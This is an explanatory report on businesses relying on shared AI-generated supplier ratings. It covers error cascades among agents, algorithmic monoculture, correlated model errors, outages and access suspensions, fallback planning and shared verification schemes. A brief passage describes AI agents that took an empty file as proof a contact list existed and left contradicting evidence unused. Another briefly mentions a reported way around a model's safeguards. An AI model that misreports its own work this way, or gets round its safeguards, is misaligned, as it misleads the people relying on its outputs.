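Blocking every message would do more harm than good. When the upstream answer was right, removing it lowered the receiver's accuracy by 21 to 25 percentage points. To break even, a filter would have to be right about 66% of the time when it blocked a message on a database task, and about 94% of the time on one question-answering task.

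### Adoption and correction

Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, model the spread of an error with two rates. The adoption rate *β* is the chance that an agent takes up the error from one upstream agent in one round, and the correction rate *δ* is the chance that an agent holding the error drops it. An agent that reads *k* agents who all hold the error adopts it with probability

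1 − (1 − *β*)^*k*.

They planted an outdated notice about a data source in six widely used agent frameworks and fitted the rates to what followed:

| Arrangement of agents | Adoption rate | Correction rate |
|---|---|---|
| Chain: each passes work to the next | 0.92 | 0.005 |
| Star: one central agent deals with the rest | 0.67 | 0 |
| Mesh: agents read one another | 0.37 | 0.025 |

The mesh has the lowest adoption rate, but an agent in it receives the error from several others. If three of them have the error, the chance that the agent adopts it in that round is 1 − 0.63³, or 75%. In five of the six frameworks, every agent ended up with the error, even where some agents were assigned to review the work.

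In the two star-shaped frameworks, an error planted in the central agent reached every agent, while one planted in an agent at the edge reached 10% of agents in one framework and 16% in the other. A rating service with 200 customers is at the centre of a star, so a check on the service protects far more firms than the same check at one customer.

These correction rates probably understate how often agents would correct ordinary errors. Xie and colleagues made the notice plausible and put it in the first agent's system instructions, which models learn to trust. An agent with access to the true data source might have rejected the notice.

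In another experiment, passing text along a chain reduced unsupported claims. *Hallucination Cascade* (Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues, 2026) had up to three agents answer general-knowledge questions in turn. Over three agents, a score for unsupported claims fell from 0.422 to 0.272, although factual accuracy slipped from 0.789 to 0.769. Each agent saw the original question and all the earlier answers, and could draw on its own knowledge. An agent that receives only a summary of a private company's accounts has much less information for correcting errors in it. The later answers may also have contained fewer unsupported claims because they were more cautious, which would fit the small loss of accuracy.

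Agents can have evidence of an error and still fail to act on it. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, analysed 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. In 72% of them, something in the record contradicted the error before the run failed, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. The study covers only failures, so it cannot show how often agents use such evidence and succeed. The findings also rely on a language model's reading of the records, though it had to point to a specific step for each finding.

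A firm can add checks to its own chain, but usually not between the rating service and the service's data supplier. Reid and colleagues warn that agents from different organisations can produce failures that no single organisation's controls can reach. The firm therefore has more reason to get the original figures along with the rating, so that its first check uses numbers instead of prose.

### When acceptance looks like evidence

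People are often reassured when others have already accepted a conclusion, but this is misleading if the others only copied one another instead of checking it. In what economists call an *information cascade*, people follow earlier decisions and ignore their own evidence, so later decisions add no information.

Suppose firms decide one after another whether to use a new supplier, which is equally likely to be good or bad. Each firm runs a private check that is right 70% of the time, and sees earlier firms' decisions but not the results of their checks. If a firm's evidence is evenly balanced, it follows its own check.

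1. The first firm's check is favourable, so it accepts.
2. The second firm's check is also favourable, so it accepts too.
3. The third firm's check is unfavourable. But the two acceptances imply two favourable checks, which outweigh its own, so it accepts.
4. The fourth firm can work out that the third would have accepted whatever its check found. The fourth is therefore in the same position and also accepts, as does every later firm.

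Even after 199 firms have accepted the supplier, their decisions reflect only two checks, which together imply an 84% chance that the supplier is good. If the supplier is bad, the chance that the firms end up accepting it is 0.09/(0.09 + 0.49), or about 16%, where 0.09 is the chance that two checks in a row are wrong and 0.49 is the chance that both are right. When the two checks differ, they cancel out and the process starts again. If all 200 firms published their findings instead of only their decisions, the majority finding would almost never be wrong.

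Everyone in this example behaves sensibly, and the first two firms check. An inherited AI conclusion may never have been checked. If ten firms accept every rating they receive, they would also have accepted a wrong one, so their acceptance leaves the chance of error at 2%.

A buyer usually doesn't know which firms checked a rating. Suppose there is a 10% chance that all ten ran independent checks that each catch half of errors, and a 90% chance that none did. If all ten accept the rating, the chance that it is wrong falls only from 2% to about 1.8%. If the buyer knew that even one of them had checked, it would fall to about 1%. Firms can help by recording whether they checked a rating as well as whether they used it. The agents in the AI Village lacked such a record when they took a newly created empty file as proof that a contact list existed.

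### How a more accurate shared model can make everyone worse off

So far each firm's accuracy has been the same whether or not it shares a model. In practice, a firm is often more accurate with a shared model than on its own. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) proved in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* that firms competing for the same things can still do worse overall when they all use the shared model.

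In the main version of the model, two firms each hire one person from the same candidates. Each firm can use its own evaluator or a more accurate shared algorithm. The firms hire in random order, each taking the highest-ranked candidate still available.

A small example shows how this can go wrong. There are three candidates, one strong and two equally weak, and a firm gains only from hiring the strong one:

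| Source of the ranking | Strong candidate ranked first | Second | Last |
|---|---|---|---|
| A firm's own evaluator | 60% | 20% | 20% |
| Shared algorithm | 70% | 15% | 15% |

If both firms use the algorithm, they hire the top two names on one list. They miss the strong candidate only when the algorithm ranks that person last, so one of them hires the strong candidate 85% of the time.

If each firm uses its own evaluator, the first to choose takes a weak candidate instead of the strong one 40% of the time. When that happens, the second firm's own ranking places the strong candidate above the remaining weak one 70% of the time. Both firms therefore miss the strong candidate 40% × 30%, or 12%, of the time, so one of them hires the strong candidate 88% of the time.

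Neither firm has a reason to give up the algorithm, though. Averaged over the random order, a firm's chance of hiring the strong candidate is:

| | Rival uses its own evaluator | Rival uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Firm uses its own evaluator | 44% | 40.5% |
| Firm uses the algorithm | 50.5% | 42.5% |

Each firm does better with the algorithm, whatever its rival does. When both use it, each gets 42.5% instead of 44%. The total is highest, at 91%, when one firm uses the algorithm and the other uses its own evaluator, but neither wants to be the firm without the algorithm.

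The loss disappears if the algorithm is much better than the evaluators. In this example, sharing the algorithm beats using two separate evaluators if it ranks the strong candidate last less than 12% of the time. Kleinberg and Raghavan's theorem likewise concerns algorithms that are better than the evaluators by a limited amount. It also requires certain conditions on how rankings go wrong, and these do not always hold. Under one standard ranking model, sharing makes no difference, and under another a firm can do better by using the same ranking as its rival.

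The losses they calculated were mostly small. With three firms and four candidates, each firm's average gain was 0.551 with the algorithm and 0.552 without it. In another case the loss was about 4%. They could also construct cases in which the firms gained overall with their own evaluators but lost with the algorithm.

*Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos, 2026) bounds the damage for any number of firms and sources of advice. If no firm can gain by being the only one to switch sources, the total value of the people hired is at least half of what the best assignment of sources would achieve. The result assumes that no hire has negative value and that each ranking is more likely to put any two candidates in the right order than the wrong one.

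The proof compares the actual market with the best assignment, in which each firm hires a particular candidate. If at least half of the best assignment's value lies in candidates whom other firms have already hired, the market has captured that half. Otherwise, at least half is still available when the firms choose, and they could expect to get it by switching source. No firm gains by switching, so they must already be doing at least as well. A guarantee of half is weak by itself, but the losses in the worked cases were far smaller.

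None of this applies when firms do not compete. If a supplier can serve all 200 firms, one firm's order does not affect the others' choices, and the more accurate rating is better for everyone on average. If good suppliers have limited capacity, the hiring model applies reasonably well.

### Applicants whom every firm rejects

Applicants may care less about the average quality of hires than about having a second chance at another firm. Kim and colleagues simulated hiring with 20 language models that scored 60 résumés against job descriptions. Each firm interviewed the top quarter of applicants on its model's list. If 20 firms had each ranked applicants at random, the chance of an applicant being rejected by all of them would have been 0.75²⁰, or 0.3%. When each firm picked one of the 20 models at random, about 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere. If all the firms had used one model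 for the same job, they would have interviewed the same quarter of applicants and rejected the other 75%.

The 20% figure includes people who were unsuited to the job. Twenty good recruiters would also all reject some applicants, so the simulation measures how much the models agree, not how many people they wrongly reject. It still shows that applying to 20 firms with different models can give an applicant far less than 20 independent chances.

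*Monoculture Robust Learning* (Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold, 2026) explains one way that models can all reject the same qualified people. Suppose a kind of qualified applicant makes up 0.1% of the population, and 20 firms train models on one shared sample of 1,000 people. There is a 37% chance that the sample contains nobody of that kind, so that every model is trained without an example of them. Increasing the sample to 5,000 people lowers that chance to 0.7%. If these applicants are missing from the sample, retraining the models with different random settings won't help. Retraining can help when the sample does include them and a model's error came from chance in the training.

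### What applicants gain from a shared algorithm

Counting rejections doesn't account for firms' need to fill places. Peng and Garg (2023), in *Monoculture in Matching Markets*, modelled a market with many firms, a fixed number of places and applicants who prefer some firms to others. In their model, the same number of applicants find a place whether firms share an algorithm or evaluate separately, because a firm whose offers are turned down makes more offers.

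In the model, when firms share an algorithm, an applicant who scores well with one firm scores well with all of them, gets offers from every firm and joins their favourite. Everyone who finds a place therefore gets their first choice, whereas separate evaluations more often leave people with a firm lower on their list. Applicants as a group do better under the shared algorithm, measured by how highly they rank the firm they join.

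Firms that share one evaluation of applicants do worse than firms that evaluate them separately, because they all act on the same mistakes. When many firms evaluate separately, a strong applicant whom one firm underrates will probably impress another. Peng and Garg prove that as the number of these firms grows, almost all the places go to the best applicants, as long as very large evaluation errors are rare enough. This holds even if each firm's evaluation is poor.

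Applicants can reasonably disagree about which system is better. A strong applicant is almost certain of a place under separate evaluation but may not get the preferred one, whereas a shared algorithm gives the same person a better chance of their first choice but a real risk of getting no place. People who can submit only a few applications have a clearer reason to favour a shared algorithm. In a market version of Kim and colleagues' simulation, applying to 30 firms instead of one roughly doubled the chance of a job when all the firms used the same model, and raised it about sevenfold when the firms ranked people at random.

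The same simulation also tested the prediction about firms. As predicted, firms hired the best-rated people least reliably when they all used one randomly chosen model. But they did best when they used the latest models from five companies, even though those models' errors were more alike than those of models picked at random, because their better accuracy outweighed the loss of variety. The researchers based the quality ratings on their own labels for a small set of résumés, so the order of the results is more informative than the size of the differences.

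None of these results makes a biased shared algorithm acceptable. Peng and Garg point out that their model does not cover the risk of a shared algorithm spreading racial or economic bias across a whole market.

### Whether people absorb the models' errors

A shared error affects fewer decisions if readers still use their own judgement. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, looked for such errors in forecasts on Metaculus, a website where people estimate the probability of future events. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro forecast 568 questions whose answers were already known, and their errors had an average correlation of 0.77.

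That figure probably overstates how much bias the models share. Spiro measured an error as the forecast probability minus the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Two forecasters who always answer 50% have perfectly correlated errors by this measure, even if they have never seen each other's work, because their forecasts are compared with the same outcomes.

To see whether people had absorbed the errors, Spiro examined 179 questions that were open both before and after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. The crowd's forecasts moved towards the models' answers, but they also moved towards the truth, as forecasts usually do when more information arrives. After allowing for this, a 10-point gap between the crowd and the models was associated with a shift of only 0.2 points towards the models, which could easily be chance. The 95% confidence interval ran from 0.3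 points away from the models to 0.7 points towards them.

This is some evidence that shared model errors do not automatically become shared human errors, but the study had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect as small as the one it estimated. A reliable test would need about 500 questions. The "after" forecasts also date from early 2023, a few months after ChatGPT's release but before the models came out, so people could not have copied these particular models.

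Metaculus forecasters are also unusually skilled. Their average squared error was 0.084, about half that of the best model, so they had good reason to trust their own forecasts. A purchasing clerk with no other information about a supplier is much more likely to accept the rating, and a system that passes the rating on automatically leaves no room for judgement.

### Signs of a common origin

A firm that buys ratings from two services may be getting both from the same model. Comparing the content of the services' mistakes is a better way to detect this than comparing their names or writing style, which are weak evidence because one service can reword another's output.

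Suppose two unrelated systems each misread the debts of 2% of suppliers, and when both misread the same accounts, they arrive at the same wrong figure once in 100 times. If their errors are independent, they will share a wrong figure for about four suppliers in a million. Two services that pass on the output of a single model with the same error rate will share a wrong figure for 2% of suppliers. A single shared wrong figure therefore multiplies the odds of a common origin by 5,000. If the unrelated systems tend to misread the same difficult accounts, so that one misreads half of those the other misreads, the multiplier falls to 200, which is still strong evidence. A shared correct figure is almost no evidence of a common origin, since any two good systems will usually agree on it.

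The Google and Writer models in Kim and colleagues' data are nearly identical. They chose different wrong answers on only about four of the roughly 3,100 questions that both got wrong. A buyer should treat them as one source, although this overlap does not prove that one model came from the other.

Other signs are weaker and have innocent explanations that a firm should rule out:

| What the firm notices | Possible innocent explanation | How to tell |
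|---|---|---|
| Both services give the same odd figure | Both copied a misprint in the accounts | Look at the original page |
| Both change many ratings on the same day | New accounts or court records came out | See whether suppliers with no new documents changed too |
| Both reverse the same ratings when the firm rewords its question | Those suppliers are close to the limit | Repeat the test on clear cases |
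| Both miss the same lawsuit | The register is hard to search | Ask each service which registers it searched |
| Both cite many sources | The sources are separate | Follow the citations back and compare dates |

The last check matters because ten web pages can repeat one AI-generated article. A firm should count the original observations behind a claim, such as a court record or a set of accounts, not the pages that mention it. It should also compare figures before wording. In Singh and Pawar's chain, a false cost became a percentage and then a story about supply chains, and a search for matching words would not have connected the three.

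The firm can also run a test, much as Xie and colleagues followed a planted notice through their agents. It invents a supplier whose accounts include a distinctive but harmless detail, such as a warehouse with an invented name. It clearly marks the accounts as a test and gives them to one service, with that service's agreement. If the other service later mentions the warehouse, information is passing between the two. Even if it doesn't, the services may still run the same model separately, so the firm should also give both the same set of difficult accounts and compare their wrong answers.

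## Planning for the originating service to fail, change or be withdrawn

Two services that run unrelated models can still fail at the same time if both rent computers in the same building. A service can also keep running while its answers get worse, or a firm can lose access to it. A precaution that works in one of these cases may be useless in another.

### When the service stops

Ookla, the company behind the outage-reporting site Downdetector, counted disruptions at ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Microsoft Copilot from January 2025 to mid-April 2026. Advanced Television's *AI risk surface has shifted* (2026) gives the results for US users. A day counted as disrupted for a service if people filed more than ten times as many reports as on that service's median day. The four services had six such days between them in the first quarter of 2025, 16 in the last quarter and 51 in the first quarter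 of 2026. Claude accounted for 39 of the 51, Gemini for seven, Copilot for three and ChatGPT for two.

Part of that rise comes from growth in users. Hardly anyone reported problems with Claude in early 2025, which lowered its median for the whole period. As more people used it, an ordinary fault could produce ten times the median number of reports. ChatGPT's median was higher, but it still had four of the five largest days, including one with about 68,000 reports.

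The two services look much more alike in the companies' own figures. Surfing Complexity's *Grow fast and overload things* (2026) reports that ChatGPT's status page showed 98.86% availability in early March. Uptime Institute's *As AI models improve, availability lags behind* (2026) gives about 99.05% over the 90 days to late April for Claude's API, the interface that other companies' software uses. That is roughly 20 hours of disruption. But each company decides what to record as an incident, so a firm's log of its own failed requests is a better guide than either source.

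A failure that users see in an AI service can start at another company. IEEE ComSoc's *Ookla* (2026) describes a fault at Amazon's cloud business, AWS, on 20 October 2025 that led to more than 315,000 US reports and spread to AI services. Customers may never learn whether two AI services failed for the same reason, as happened on 3 September 2026:

| Service | Trouble began (Pacific Time) | Trouble ended | Company's explanation |
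|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 6:23 a.m. | 9:16 a.m. | An infrastructure issue |
| Grok | About 6:30 a.m. | 10:05 a.m. | An outage at its Memphis data centre |
| ChatGPT | 7:43 a.m. | 8:17 a.m., with more errors later | A routing error |

The Claude and Grok outages may well have had the same cause. The two services failed within minutes of each other, and Anthropic rents computers from SpaceXAI, which makes Grok. SpaceXAI apologised to unnamed "compute partners", but according to Engadget's *SpaceXAI apologizes for outage that affected Grok and other 'compute partners'* (2026), Anthropic had not said whether the Memphis outage affected Claude.

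ChatGPT's trouble is harder to link to the other outages. ITPro's *Outages at OpenAI, Anthropic, and xAI should be a wake-up call* reports no downtime that day at the three largest cloud companies or at the network company Cloudflare. It also mentions a theory that Claude and Grok users switched to ChatGPT and overloaded it. A routing error is consistent with that theory but doesn't confirm it. Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026) found no public confirmation of a common cause.

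User reports were also a poor guide to what happened that morning. According to Notebookcheck, ChatGPT drew more than 35,000 reports at its peak and Claude about 1,400, although Claude's problems lasted much longer.

Overlapping outages greatly reduce the value of a second service. If two services are each down 1% of the time and fail independently, both are down for about 53 minutes a year. If half of one service's downtime coincides with the other's, both are down for about 44 hours. On 3 September, ChatGPT's routing error alone overlapped with Claude's problems for 34 minutes, nearly two-thirds of the 53 minutes expected in a year from independent failures. One morning cannot establish how often such overlaps happen.

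### When the service changes without notice

An outage is at least obvious. In August and September 2025, Claude kept answering while three faults made some of its answers worse. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* explains what went wrong:

- From 5 August, Anthropic sent about 0.8% of requests for its Sonnet 4 model to servers configured for much longer inputs. A routine change in how it spread traffic between servers then made the fault worse, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16% of requests.
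- On 25 August, a wrong setting on some servers caused the model to produce unlikely tokens, such as Thai characters in an English answer.
- At about the same time, new code for choosing tokens exposed a bug in a compiler, which sometimes dropped the most probable token. An older workaround had been hiding the bug, and Anthropic removed it in the belief that the new code had fixed the cause.

Users began complaining in early August, but Anthropic couldn't at first distinguish the complaints from the usual variation in feedback. Its tests missed the decline partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. The faults affected different models and platforms at different rates, so the complaints seemed to have no pattern, and privacy controls limited which conversations engineers could read. When complaints jumped on 29 August, nobody connected them with that day's traffic change.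 Anthropic's public incident record, *Model output quality* (2025), lists the problem as resolved on 17 September, six weeks after the first fault began.

A customer would have struggled to detect the first fault. When 0.8% of requests went to a wrong server, a firm sending 100 test requests had only a 55% chance of reaching one, and that server might still have returned the right rating. Because follow-up requests tended to go to the same server, one customer could get a run of bad answers while another got none. The rate also varied by host. The routing fault never affected more than 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon's platform, and it affected less than 0.0004% on Google's.

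A product can get worse even when the model behind it stays the same, so a firm that keeps to one model version may still receive worse work. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes three changes to its coding tool in March and April 2026. Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning, introduced a bug that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning, and told the model to keep its answers short. Weeks of internal testing had shown no harm from the length instruction, but a broader set of tests later linked it to a 3% drop on one evaluation. Companies that called the models through the API were unaffected.

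Customers of a closed model can't run the statistical tests that detect a substituted model, but they can monitor its answers. For example, a firm could keep the documents for 200 suppliers whose correct ratings it knows and send them to the service every month, at a cost of $300.

With 200 *new* cases each month, the number of errors would vary by chance. If the firm investigated whenever it found nine or more errors, it would raise a false alarm in about 2% of months and would notice a rise in the error rate from 2% to 5% only about two-thirds of the time. Reusing the same cases removes much of this noise. If the service usually gets the same four wrong and then gets ten wrong, at least six ratings have changed for the same documents.

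The firm should run the set several times at the start to learn how many ratings change by chance. It should also compare the debt figures, which can shift before any rating does. It should spread the requests over several days in case a fault affects only some servers. Over time, it should replace some cases, because a newer model's training data may include news of which suppliers went bankrupt.

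### When access ends

On 12 June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop any foreign national from using its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) explains that the order applied inside and outside the United States and included Anthropic's own foreign employees. To be sure of complying, the company disabled both models for all customers that day. Fortune (2026) reports that the Commerce Department issued the order using its export-control powers.

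Trade publications now cite the episode as a warning about dependence on one vendor. Dunham (2026), in *The case for keeping your AI options open*, describes an order to suspend access for every customer worldwide. The order itself covered only foreign nationals, but American customers also lost access to the models.

Anthropic understood that the government was worried about a way around Fable 5's safeguards. It called the finding narrow and said other public models could do the same things. Customers had no part in the dispute and received no warning. According to *Fable's Return and Fallout*, Anthropic restored access to Fable 5 on 1 July, 19 days after the order.

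Buying through an intermediary did not help, because Vercel, which gives developers access to AI models through a single gateway, also cut off Fable 5 for everyone. devtake's *Days after opening Fable 5 to the public* quotes the notice in which Vercel said it did not know "if or when" access would return. The law firm Greenberg Traurig noted that customers could still use Anthropic's other models, including Claude Opus 4.8.

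An AI company can lose access to the computers it rents. Willison's *Notes on the xAI/Anthropic data center deal* (2026) quotes a SpaceX filing under which either side can end Anthropic's computer lease on 90 days' notice. It also reports that Elon Musk reserved the right to take the computers back if Anthropic's AI "engages in actions that harm humanity". A firm that buys supplier ratings could therefore lose them because of a dispute between two companies with which it has no contract.

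Companies also retire products permanently, including those with good outage records. In early March 2026, OpenAI's video generator Sora was the only OpenAI or Anthropic service that Surfing Complexity found to have at least 99.9% availability. By 2 April, RiskTemplate's *AI Operational Resilience* (2026) had cited Sora's shutdown as an example of the risk of relying on one vendor, and warned that OpenAI can end a product with 30 days' notice.

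Retiring a closed model also makes its old conclusions harder to check, since nobody outside the company that ran it can re-run it. If a supplier disputes last year's rating, the firm can check it only against the records it kept. It should therefore store the input documents, the model version and the quoted evidence with each important rating.

### Finding the dependencies

Few firms know what they would lose. In a survey by IBM's *Do you control your AI—or just think you do?*, only 18% of executives said that their organisation kept an up-to-date list of the AI systems it used. IBM sells products for managing AI, so it benefits from such a result. A firm can make its own list as follows:

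1. List every conclusion the firm inherits, including those inside other products, such as a risk flag in purchasing software.
2. Trace each one to a model and version, the company that hosts it, and the cloud or data centre where it runs. Ask the vendor which of these it can change without telling customers.
3. Estimate what a day without each conclusion would cost and how many days it would take to replace, then rank the conclusions by the two numbers multiplied together.
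4. Choose an alternative for those at the top of the list, and regularly use it for real work.
5. Send the fixed set of known cases to both the service and the alternative each month.

The third step can rank a service with a small daily loss above one with a larger daily loss. If losing a fraud alert costs $5,000 a day and replacing it takes two days, $10,000 is at risk. Losing a rating might cost only $500 a day, but if replacing it takes 60 days, $30,000 is at risk, so the rating should get an alternative first.

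The second step reveals suppliers that different brands share. In November 2026, Zurich Insurance Group and the University of St. Gallen published a report on this problem. According to Business Quarter's *Shared AI weaknesses threaten business resilience* (2026), the report found that AI systems that seem independent often share infrastructure, data and ways of making decisions, so a firm's vendors may still fail together even if it uses several. University of St. Gallen's *AI Resilience* (2026) warns that such failures could spread across whole industries.

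A map of suppliers can show that two services use the same data centre and may stop together. But Netzwoche's *HSG und Zurich warnen vor schwer erkennbaren KI-Risiken* (2026) stresses that systems from different vendors can also fail alike because their data and decision rules are similar. A supplier map won't show this similarity, so the firm also has to compare the systems' wrong answers on known cases.

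The map will have gaps even for infrastructure. Almost four months after Anthropic signed its lease, its customers could not tell whether a failure in Memphis had taken Claude down. When a vendor won't say where its service runs, it is prudent to assume that the service shares a data centre with the alternative.

### Choosing and testing an alternative

The three best-documented incidents would have defeated different fallbacks:

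| Fallback for a firm that uses Claude | Serving faults, 2025 | Suspension, June 2026 | Outage, 3 September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| An older Claude model | Unreliable: the faults affected several models | Worked: Opus 4.8 stayed available | Failed: Opus 4.8 and 4.6 had errors too |
| The same model through another host | Mostly worked | Failed: Anthropic disabled it for all customers | Unclear |
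| Another company's model | Worked | Worked | Depended on the company: ChatGPT and Grok also had trouble, but Gemini had no official outage |

Another company's model is the best single choice here, provided it runs on different infrastructure. A copy of an open-weight model on the firm's own computers would have kept working in all three cases, but the firm would have to deal with its own outages.

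Surveys of executives give different impressions of how hard it is to switch AI vendors. In IBM's survey, 71% said that changing their main AI vendor or model would be difficult. Zapier asked 500 American executives, and 89% thought they could switch vendors within a month. These results are compatible, because a difficult change can still take less than a month. IBM and Zapier also both sell products that promise flexibility, and opinions about switching are weaker evidence than an actual attempt.

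Companies in other industries deliberately cause failures to test their systems. Team8's *Healthcare Cyber Resilience* (2026) gives the examples of Netflix, which randomly disables its own servers, and Visa, which holds regular "disaster days". A rating customer could block the service for one day a quarter and make that day's decisions with the alternative. This would expose serious practical obstacles that a test on 200 stored cases would miss, such as an expired password or a spending limit too low for the extra work.

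### What a fallback costs

Suppose the alternative gets 5% of ratings wrong instead of the service's 2%, at an extra cost of $12 per rating. If a late rating costs the firm $4 a day, waiting is cheaper only if the service returns within three days. A firm should therefore have waited on 3 September and switched on 12 June.

Nobody knows at the start how long an interruption will last. One sensible rule is to wait until the delay has cost as much as switching would, which here takes three days, and then switch. If the service returns sooner, waiting was the right choice. Otherwise, the firm will have spent $24 on a rating that would have cost $12 if it had switched immediately. The rule never costs more than twice as much as the best possible choice. If delaying an urgent rating costs $50 a day, the firm would switch after about six hours.

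The alternative is valuable in a long suspension. During a 19-day suspension, about 6,300 ratings would fall due and wait 9.5 days on average, costing the firm about $240,000 at $4 per rating per day. Making them all with the alternative would add about 190 wrong ratings, costing $76,000. The alternative would therefore save about $165,000, minus whatever the firm loses while deciding to switch. Testing it on the 200 known cases costs $3,600 a year, which is worthwhile if the chance of such a suspension is above roughly 2% a year.

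A firm that already checks the service with another company's model has a ready alternative and knows how often that model is wrong. But if that model replaces the service, nothing checks the new ratings. In the earlier example with correlated errors, the check caught 100 of the service's 200 wrong ratings a month. If the second model worked alone at the same 2% error rate, all 200 of its monthly errors would go undetected.

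Analysts can replace only a small part of the service. If each rating takes an analyst 40 minutes, or $20 of work at $30 an hour, 333 ratings a day would need 28 analysts. A firm with two could rate 24 suppliers a day, about 7% of the total. The two analysts should handle the ratings where an error would do the most harm and leave the rest to the alternative.

Even those two analysts may be out of practice. Team8 argues that healthcare organisations assume they can go back to manual methods, and that this is becoming less true every year. Team8 is an investor, so this is weak evidence, but the argument is plausible. When a service does all the routine work, new staff never learn how to do it, and experienced staff leave or forget.

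To stay in practice, the analysts could rate 20 suppliers a month without seeing the service's answers, at a cost of $400. For the same money, these ratings would also give the firm a small independent check, because the analysts are unlikely to make all the same mistakes as the model.

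## Sharing a few checks among many consumers

If all 200 firms re-derive every rating, they spend $3 million a month. If they instead pay jointly for three re-derivations of each rating, the bill, including the original derivation, is $60,000 a month, or $300 per firm.

Suppose, as before, that each of the three checking models repeats half of the service's 200 monthly errors, and that all three repeat the same 60. At least one model disagrees with the service on each of the other 140, and an analyst settles each disagreement once for everyone. The models also raise up to 300 false alarms, so settling all the disagreements costs at most $8,800. If the analyst is always right, the corrections save $11.2 million a month, because each wrong rating would have cost 200 firms $400 apiece.

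Under the cheaper scheme, the remaining 60 errors reach every firm at once, and three checkers know less than 200 firms do. Suppose each firm has a 1% chance of holding evidence that would expose a particular error, such as an unpaid invoice. There is an 87% chance that at least one of the 200 firms holds it, but only a 3% chance that at least one of three equally well-informed checkers does. The firms can keep most of the benefit of their wider knowledge by letting anyone object to a shared rating. They must also agree on one definition of low risk, and anyone who wants a false rating accepted has only three checkers to deceive or bribe.

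### Why firms wait for someone else to check

Take the earlier check that catches half of all errors. It prevents $4.00 of losses per rating at each firm that sees the result, and it costs $2.29, including the settling of flags. If two firms can both see the result, one firm's gain per rating is:

| | Other firm pays | Other firm doesn't pay |
|---|---|---|
| This firm pays | $1.71 | $1.71 |
| This firm doesn't pay | $4.00 | $0 |

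Each firm would rather pay for the check than go without it, but it gains most when the other firm pays. If they can't agree on who pays, each might pay for some ratings at random and hope the other covers the rest. When paying and waiting are worth the same to each firm, 33% of ratings get no check. With 200 firms, 57% get none, although each check would then prevent $800 of losses.

This calculation assumes that every firm is right about what the others do. In practice, a firm may assume that somebody has checked a rating that 199 others use, which makes the firm even less likely to pay for a check.

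Some checks are worth buying only if several firms share the cost. When the service's error rate is 1%, a firm that buys the same check alone loses $0.19 per rating. If 200 firms share it, each pays about a cent and saves $2.00.

### The verifier's dilemma

Luu, Teutsch and colleagues (2015) found a similar problem in blockchains and named it the *verifier's dilemma*. A blockchain is a ledger that many computers maintain together. Operators called miners compete to add the next block of transactions and win a reward. Jain, Saxena and colleagues (2016) explain in *How to verify computation with a rational network* that miners are required to check every transaction but are not paid for doing so. A miner that skips a slow check gets a head start on the next block.

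This happened to Bitcoin on 4 July 2015, just after a stricter rule on digital signatures took effect. A small miner that had not upgraded produced an invalid block. Miners with roughly half of the network's computing power had signalled that they would enforce the rule, but they were not fully checking blocks and built on the invalid one. The invalid chain grew to six blocks in 100 minutes, and several large miners lost more than $50,000 of income. Up-to-date software that checked blocks itself rejected the chain, but simpler wallets could show payments on it as confirmed.

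Wilcox pointed out on a developers' mailing list that nobody can see how many miners skip the checks until one of them builds on a bad block. A long record without accidents is therefore weak evidence that anyone is checking. The problem also depends on how much work a check takes. *Data-Driven Model-Based Analysis of the Ethereum Verifier's Dilemma* (2020) found that the problem's effect on Ethereum, another blockchain, was small at the time but would grow with the size of blocks.

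Rewarding checkers does not solve the problem by itself. *Proof-of-Learning with Incentive Security* (2024) proves that if checkers report only "success" or "fail", no scheme has a stable outcome in which the provider and the checkers all act honestly with certainty. If the provider never cheats, a checker can report "success" without checking and always be right. Once checkers stop checking, the provider can gain by cheating.

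A fixed bounty for each error gives less incentive to check as the service improves. At a 2% error rate, a $1.50 check that catches half of errors finds one per 100 ratings, so the bounty must exceed $150 to cover the cost of checking. At 0.2%, it must exceed $1,500. That is still far less than the $80,000 that 200 firms would together lose, but somebody has to keep raising the bounty as the error rate falls.

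One remedy is to plant errors, so that a checker always has something to find. Zhao, Chen and Zhou (2024), in *It Takes Two*, note that this is hard on a blockchain, where no central party can judge the checkers. It is easier for the 200 firms, which can appoint a judge. Another remedy is to require evidence that a checker could not produce by guessing. In *VeriLLM* (2025), a system for checking language models, each verifier must commit to values from its own calculation before learning which ones it will have to reveal. Checking jobs also look the same as ordinary ones, so a verifier can't single them out for careful work.

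### Four ways to organise a shared check

| Arrangement | Who pays | Who can object | If the checker is wrong or captured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent rebuilds | Volunteers, sponsors or large users | Anyone who repeats the build | Another rebuilder can expose a false match, but a fault in the source survives |
| Acceptance unless challenged | Users, through fees for random audits; whoever loses a dispute | Anyone, before a deadline | Voters can approve a false result or punish an honest provider |
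| Common auditor | All consumers, or the service | Consumers, if the contract allows appeals | Every consumer inherits the mistake |
| Public register | Members or a public body | Any reader | False entries stay open to challenge, but readers may count copies as checks |

The practice of independently rebuilding programs comes from open-source software. A build is *reproducible* if anyone who compiles the same source code with the same tools gets a bit-for-bit identical program. Projects such as Debian, a version of Linux, publish programs that outsiders can rebuild and compare with the official copy. A single honest rebuilder can report a mismatch, and others can check that report by repeating the build.

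Rebuilding a program from its source won't reveal a fault in that source. In 2024 an engineer investigating slow logins found a back door in XZ Utils, a widely used compression tool. The malicious code was in the official release files, so anyone who rebuilt the program from them would have reproduced the back door. Re-running a model reproduces its mistakes in the same way.

Rebuilders do their work whether or not anyone suspects a fault. Alves, Stephens and colleagues (2026), in *EigenAI*, describe a cheaper system that accepts a model's answer unless somebody challenges it:

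1. The operator running the model puts up a deposit. For each request, it publishes a signed receipt and an encrypted copy of the request and answer.
2. The answer remains provisional for a fixed period, during which anyone can demand a re-run.
3. After a challenge, the system draws a committee of verifiers, weighted by their own deposits. They re-run the request and compare the answers byte by byte.
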